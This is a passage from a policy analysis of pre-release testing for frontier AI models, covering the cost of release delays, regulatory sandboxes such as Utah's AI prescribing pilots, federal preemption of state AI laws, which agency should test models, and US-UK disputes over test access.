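In August, a 30-day wait could have erased Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but only about a fifth of its lead over the best Chinese model. Leads can also disappear much faster than the table suggests. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. On another index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) but had dropped to third less than three weeks later (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the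 #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

If Anthropic alone had held back Fable 5.2 for 30 days, OpenAI's model would have come out three weeks before it, whereas the release order would have stayed the same if both companies had waited. A waiting period therefore distorts competition much less when every leading developer has to observe it, which voluntary schemes cannot require.

The calculation is rough, because the error in a single score is larger than the differences it is used to measure. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November, although the model had not been replaced. Higher scores also do not translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own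 work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

The calculation also doesn't account for who loses during the wait. Most users can keep using the previous model, but a hospital whose software has a flaw that only the new model can find may be worse off. If every model waits 30 days, users stay 30 days behind rather than falling further behind with each release. The company can use the new model in its own research during the wait, so its next model need not be late. A rule that also delayed internal use would cause larger losses, especially as AI does more of that research.

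If a new model would bring $6 billion a year more in benefits than the one it replaces, waiting 30 days to release it would cost about $500 million. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. A month of testing could plausibly reduce the risk that much for a model with new and dangerous abilities, but not for a minor update.

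### Ways to keep the cost down

Thresholds reduce the burden on companies whose models are unlikely to be dangerous. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the state frontier laws, and the FRONTIER Act's tiers put the heaviest duties on the biggest spenders. But companies may stay small to avoid a threshold. Luis Garicano and colleagues (2016) found that many French firms stopped growing at 49 employees because extra labour rules applied from 50. An AI developer has less reason to stop just below a computing threshold, since more computing power usually makes a better model. Revenue thresholds are easier to avoid, for example by delaying a product's launch.

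A fixed review period keeps an agency from delaying a product indefinitely, but it can rush the agency. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Clear criteria may be a safer way to save time. Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device waited 34% longer than the companies that followed it, and that small companies were less likely to go first. Stern also found that publishing objective guidelines shortened reviews. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so, as Ropes & Gray points out, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

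Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if an agency misses its review deadline. American companies can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing their plans with the FDA, unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would stop an understaffed agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it would allow some models to be released unchecked.

In a staged release, a few users get a model before everyone else. Companies already do this for their own reasons, and Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when it topped the index. Early access provides some of the benefits while checking continues. But if defenders use it to fix software, ending the staged release before people install the fixes could leave them exposed to attack. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, study published security fixes that had not yet reached users of the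 Firefox browser. It built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Ropes & Gray warns that staging could also give companies chosen as "trusted partners" under the executive order a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait.

Regulatory sandboxes let companies try new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it than comparable firms outside, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The regulator chose which firms to admit, so some might have attracted investors anyway. The result also doesn't show whether customers were as safe as they would have been under the normal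 rules.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that combines a sandbox with oversight that becomes lighter as evidence accumulates. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit, starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system uses facial photographs and structured medical information to choose among preapproved treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

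ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of prescriptions every week.

The early stages can rule out common problems but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it is probably below 0.6%. That may be good enough for creams whose main risk is skin irritation, particularly since a doctor can change the treatment.

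Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure means little unless we also know how often two clinicians agree with each other. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, along with a measured rate of disagreement among humans. Companies should also publish the results that justified each move to lighter oversight.

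An earlier Utah pilot shows that even gradual schemes can divide experts. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Doctors check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then a random 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass complicated cases to a doctor and that patients can always ask for one. Hooper Lundy adds that none of the reported incidents posed more than a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

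Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system might count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Utah wants 12 months of data before it changes its laws permanently, while a bill from Senator Ted Cruz would, according to Hooper Lundy, let AI developers avoid some federal rules for up to ten years, a period that would span many generations of models.

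This approach suits products whose mistakes are frequent enough to count and mild enough to correct. A frontier model might behave well for its first million users and then help one of them make a weapon. Its developer will also probably replace it before it has much of a record. A regulator could instead loosen checks on developers whose reports have repeatedly proved accurate, as long as it still tests each new model for dangerous abilities.

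### Buyers who want proof

Checking might also speed up the use of AI. A hospital or bank that cannot test a model itself may refuse to buy it until someone it trusts has done so, and one good assessment could spare hundreds of buyers from doing their own. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) found this effect among American factories, which grew faster after earning a certificate for quality management, especially in industries where buyers had trouble learning about suppliers.

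Peltzman considered the same possibility for medicines. If doctors trusted the FDA's verdicts, they might prescribe more of each new drug, which would give companies a reason to develop more. He found no strong evidence that sales per drug had risen, and the number of new drugs fell. The factories chose to seek certificates, whereas drug companies had to satisfy the FDA, so voluntary certification may be the better guide to when checking pays for itself. But voluntary certification would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had no cautious customers.

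Governments could learn much about the balance from ordinary records. They could note when each model was ready for release, when testers received it, when testers found each serious flaw, and when it went on sale. If testers almost never found anything important after the second week, officials could cut a 30-day review to 14 days. If testers often did, the extra half a point of progress would be a small sacrifice for the longer review.

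Researchers could use staged releases to measure what people lose by waiting. When more hospitals or software companies want early access than a developer can serve, the developer could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare those with access to those still waiting by how many patients they treated or how many software flaws they fixed. To see whether the rules favour incumbents, they could track how many new developers start training frontier models in the years before and after each law takes effect, and how much developers just above a size threshold spend on compliance.

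## Which government should do the checking

Developers sell the same model in Sacramento, London and Nairobi, so one good test could serve every government. But a government can test an unreleased model only if it has access, and it can make a developer fix a problem only if it has legal power over the company. Most leading developers are American, so much of the dispute is about how far the US federal government should share the work with the states and other countries.

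### One national rule or many state rules

President Trump argued for a single national rule in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that a patchwork of 50 state regimes makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. He also objected to state laws that he thought forced developers to build ideological bias into their models. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, adds that states should not regulate AI development, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

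One serious objection to state rules is that they can affect people in other states. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so a strict California rule could change what Texans can buy, even though Texans cannot vote in California. State officials also lack the federal government's access to classified intelligence about threats.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws that cover them are nearly the same and don't apply to most start-ups. A developer that meets New York's incident-reporting deadline will also meet California's longer one. The burden would become serious if states made incompatible demands, such as one requiring companies to publish full audit reports and another requiring them to keep parts secret.

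Supporters of state laws argue that Congress is too slow. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. He fears that a federal law would prevent states from requiring more than today's minimum protections and stop them from responding to new harms.

States can also try different rules and learn from the results, as Illinois is doing with outside audits. But a developer that improves its safeguards because of an Illinois audit will probably improve them for everyone, so researchers could not measure the benefit by comparing accidents in Illinois and California. They could still learn what the audits cost and what problems they uncover.

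### Preemption from the 2025 order to the SAFE AI Act

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A president cannot preempt state law alone, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that an existing act authorises. Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws before Trump signed his December order, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

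Trump therefore relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify the most onerous ones. States with those laws would lose some federal broadband funding. He told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to spare laws on child safety, laws on states' own use of AI, and most rules on data centres.

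The technology industry welcomed the White House's March plan, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that the plan could fail for lack of consensus in Congress.

In June, the draft Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used them. Representative Trahan's office said the ban would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", meaning that similar duties would move into federal law and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

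The draft's audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years, along with its bar on state action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Unless Congress renewed them, states would have regained their powers just as the federal protections ended. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

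Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. The June draft did poorly by that measure because its frontier safety rules dealt with catastrophes, while it barred state laws on model development in general. July's FRONTIER Act comes closer. According to BillTrack50, it would preempt new state requirements on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which the bill itself regulates, but leave states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. However, a state that thought the federal audits were too weak could not require stronger ones.

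The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November, takes the opposite approach. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could shorten it to 24. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports the bill partly because it leaves room for her state's own safeguards, so resistance to preemption is not confined to Democrats. But a federal minimum would not satisfy companies that want a single rule, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

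Car emissions law suggests a compromise. For decades California could set stricter limits than the federal government if it obtained a federal waiver, and other states could copy California's limits but not set their own. Carmakers therefore faced two standards instead of 50. A similar rule for AI would let one state experiment without exposing developers to many conflicting demands.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and it had less than a month left before a new Congress took over on 3 January 2027.

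### Which federal agency

If the federal government takes on the checking, Congress could give the job to a security agency, the Commerce Department, a new agency or the regulators that already oversee particular industries.

| Home | Expertise | Openness | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency, such as the NSA | Hacking and secret knowledge of hostile states | Low, because much of the work is classified | No power to block a release under the June 2026 order |
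| Commerce Department | CAISI's experience of testing models and NIST's of writing standards | Could be high, but CAISI's recent record is poor | Testing by agreement; export controls |
| New agency | Would have to recruit it | Congress could require publication from the start | Whatever Congress grants |
| Existing sector regulators | Deep knowledge of medicine, banking or aviation, but less of frontier models | Often high, with published rules and decisions | Strong over products in their own sector, weak over general models |

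The NSA knows hacking well, but it also spies on foreign computers, so it has a reason to keep some newly discovered software flaws secret and exploit them. A tester whose only job was defence would not have this conflict of interest.

In May the administration also discussed giving a security agency a broader role, with the Pentagon safety-testing models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Such a rule would use the government's power as a customer, so it would not need a general licence, but it would leave out models that no public body wanted to buy.

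The Commerce Department already has much of the technical talent, with significant expertise concentrated in CAISI and other parts of NIST, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, ten times its 2026 budget. The department's weakness is that it also promotes American business, so the same secretary would help sell American AI abroad and decide whether it was safe.

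Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Energy Department, which would run compulsory tests under their bill. Its national laboratories have scientific skill and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, so the department could be well suited to testing for weapons risks, though it has less experience with consumer products.

A new agency could concentrate on AI and would not have to promote the industry. But it might need years to hire staff and write rules, and it would compete with CAISI for the same few experts. The White House wants Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body. That would work for a medical device, but no sector regulator was clearly responsible for the break-ins of summer 2026. The FRONTIER Act falls between these options, since it would create an Under Secretary with new powers inside an existing department.

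Several agencies can share the work. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the FAA makes and enforces the rules, so investigators can criticise the regulator. Congress could have CAISI run most tests and publish the results, ask the NSA to do the classified ones, and give another body the power to stop a model. Developers would have to deal with more officials, but a political appointee would find it harder to hide a bad result.

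### The American request to test first

Other countries also depend on decisions in Washington. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to Britain's AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

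On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

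A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers were American, and the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

The administration reversed its decision on 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal, which restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

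*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the reversal. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models because AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1. Access has since resumed in practice, at least with OpenAI. AISI tested the company's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

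The American argument for going first has some force. If a model can find flaws in a bank's software, each extra organisation that holds the model could leak it. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from a trusted ally removes only a small part of the danger. Testing in turn also takes longer. If two countries each need 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days instead of 30.

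Britain could pass a law requiring developers to give it access to their models. It could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but a developer might then launch elsewhere first. The American government could also use export controls to forbid a developer to hand over its model, as the June order against Anthropic showed. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access, but it could face the same obstacle.

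Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British auditing firms grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, act as an honest broker on research. Narayan has also planned amendments that would tighten the duty on critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related security breaches. Britain can enforce that duty without American permission, but it would learn of a dangerous model only after an attack.

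### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's test results instead of repeating the tests. By 2019, for example, the FDA had assessed the drug inspectors of every EU country and agreed to rely on their factory inspections, though it kept the right to inspect a factory itself.

Countries are more cautious about accepting one another's security tests. About 30 of them recognise one another's certificates for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria arrangement, but in 2014 they limited general recognition mostly to the less demanding levels of testing. Governments could similarly share routine AI benchmark results and keep classified weapons tests to themselves.

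A government can also accept another country's measurements without accepting its conclusions about them. Britain might accept an American finding that a model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack but disagree about whether that made the model too dangerous to release. For the measurement to be useful, both countries would need to know which version of the model the testers used, how long they let it work and whether its safeguards were on.

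At present a recognised result would have little legal effect in Britain or the United States, because neither country requires a government test before release. Recognition would mainly save testers' time. It would matter more if either country made testing compulsory, since a developer could then satisfy both governments with one test.

An international network of testing institutes has done some early work on joint testing. Its members launched it in November 2024, after a trial in which British, American and Singaporean experts led joint tests of Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes now use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. That makes their results easier to compare, but neither the software nor the joint testing obliges a member to accept another's findings.

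The British and American institutes went further in their July assessment of Kimi K3 by publishing one shared set of conclusions. But Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3, and anyone can download Llama 3.1. Governments find it harder to cooperate on an unreleased model, when one of them controls access and both want an early warning.

Political declarations have not settled which government should do the checking. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to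 develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

AISI and CAISI could find out how safely one can rely on the other by testing the same version of a model without sharing results until both had finished. Suppose AISI found 20 serious flaws, CAISI found 15, and 12 were on both lists. Biologists use a simple formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate counts, and it can also estimate the total number of flaws:

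20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together, the institutes would have found 23 different flaws, leaving about two undiscovered. CAISI would have added only three to AISI's list, so accepting AISI's results alone might be reasonable. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would rise to 100, of which the institutes would have found 32. Each institute would then have missed most of the flaws, and dropping either test would be a mistake.

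The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both use the same software and look in the same places, they will find many of the same flaws and underestimate how many remain. Planting known flaws, as in the proposed trial for auditors, would show how many both teams miss.

Good results would not help a country that could lose access at any time. The institutes could publish the dates they each receive new models. If those dates stayed close together through the next disagreement between London and Washington, other governments would have more reason to rely on shared tests rather than build their own.
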